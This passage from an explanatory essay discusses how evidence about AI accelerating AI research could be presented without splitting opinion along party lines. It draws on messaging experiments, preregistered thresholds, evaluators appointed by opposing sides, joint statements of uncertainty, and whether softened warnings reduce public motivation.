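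This is encouraging evidence that people can hear political arguments about AI without moving to opposite extremes. But the politician had no name or party, so participants had no cue to follow or resist, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when Republicans and Democrats take opposing sides. It was also about jobs, not whether AI is speeding up AI research.

The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers contacted 2,991 participants again about two months later. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The Province of Bolzano in northern Italy funded the research, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation pays one author's salary, so the money did not come from an AI company or a campaign seeking an effective advertisement.

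Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This suggests that a demonstration may influence people even without a politician involved. The equivalent for acceleration would be to show people an AI system running a research project, though one impressive project would be weak evidence of the overall pace of progress.

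### Agreeing on the test before the result

People who expect to disagree about AI acceleration can also agree on how to judge the evidence before they see it. They could choose indicators and thresholds, let opposing sides appoint the evaluators, issue joint statements about what is uncertain, and report facts separately from proposed remedies. Only reporting facts separately has much experimental support, and the experiments were on other subjects. For public opinion about AI, the other measures are still proposals.

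The dispute over the gateway belief shows why it helps to choose the comparison before seeing the data. Kahan and van der Linden's team both had the data when they disagreed about which comparison mattered. The 27-country test avoided this problem because its comparisons were preregistered.

For AI, the agreement would have to name the measure, the baseline period, the threshold and the date, so that nobody could pick the most convenient estimate afterwards. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a partial precedent, but the company both sets it and judges whether it has been met. The agreement would also need a replacement for any measure that stops working, since METR's tasks are already too easy to measure the best models.

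Letting opposing sides choose the evaluators addresses distrust more directly. In commercial arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Republicans and Democrats in Congress could appoint evaluators of AI acceleration the same way and give them all equal access to company data. A voter who distrusted one evaluator would have some reason to trust another.

The evaluators might divide according to who appointed them, which would publicize their disagreement without resolving it. They would be more useful if they had to publish the calculations they agreed on and identify the assumption on which they disagreed. By contrast, most members of Team B, the 1976 panel on Soviet weapons, came from one side of the argument. The auditors promised under the White House accord have a different weakness, because the companies they audit will hire them.

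A joint statement of uncertainty could be as short as a page. In it, METR, Anthropic and a few prominent sceptics might agree that Anthropic's models are improving faster, disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and say what data would change their minds. This would make it harder to quote one end of the range as the whole finding. It would probably also make the evidence less persuasive at first. Earlier research cited in the 27-country test found that even a little perceived disagreement among environmental scientists can weaken their message. This drawback is worth accepting when the evidence really is uncertain.

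Separating facts from remedies has the best evidence behind it. In the Zika experiment, linking the same health advice to climate change or immigration changed who was worried. Baxter-King and colleagues found that when information without a political endorsement had any effect, it moved the parties together. METR could therefore publish its measurements without recommending a policy, and leave others to argue about regulation.

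But remedies do not always divide people. Baxter-King and colleagues also told unvaccinated people that they would need to be vaccinated to enter a restaurant or travel. This made them slightly more willing to get vaccinated, with no consistent difference by party. Facts and remedies would also be hard to keep apart for long. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay combined the two, and David Sacks's reply was about the remedy.

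### The cost of a quieter warning

Avoiding division can mean toning down a warning that people need to hear. If AI is accelerating, the public is better informed when 80% of one party and 60% of the other believe it than when only 40% of each do, despite the 20-point partisan gap. Someone who waits for nearly all experts to agree may also wait too long, as the tobacco companies wanted governments to do.

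Battiston and colleagues' experiment gives this objection some support. The balanced statement made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement did not, and it increased demand for government action more than the balanced one did. A safety group that softened its message to avoid offending anyone could leave its supporters less motivated.

However, people can warn of a danger without claiming to be certain of it. Someone who sees a 20% chance of dangerous acceleration can say so and argue that it justifies outside audits, even if it doesn't justify a halt. The measures can then become stricter if the evidence gets stronger.

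Baxter-King and colleagues tested a warning of roughly this kind in one of their experiments. In the autumn of 2022, they told vaccinated Americans who had not had a booster that doctors expected another winter surge of COVID-19 but were "not yet sure how it will compare" with the previous one. They added that vaccines and boosters were the best protection. This raised the share who intended to get a booster by more than 8 percentage points compared with a briefer mention of the surge, with similar increases in both parties. These people were a receptive audience because they had already accepted one vaccine, but the warning worked even with the admission of uncertainty.
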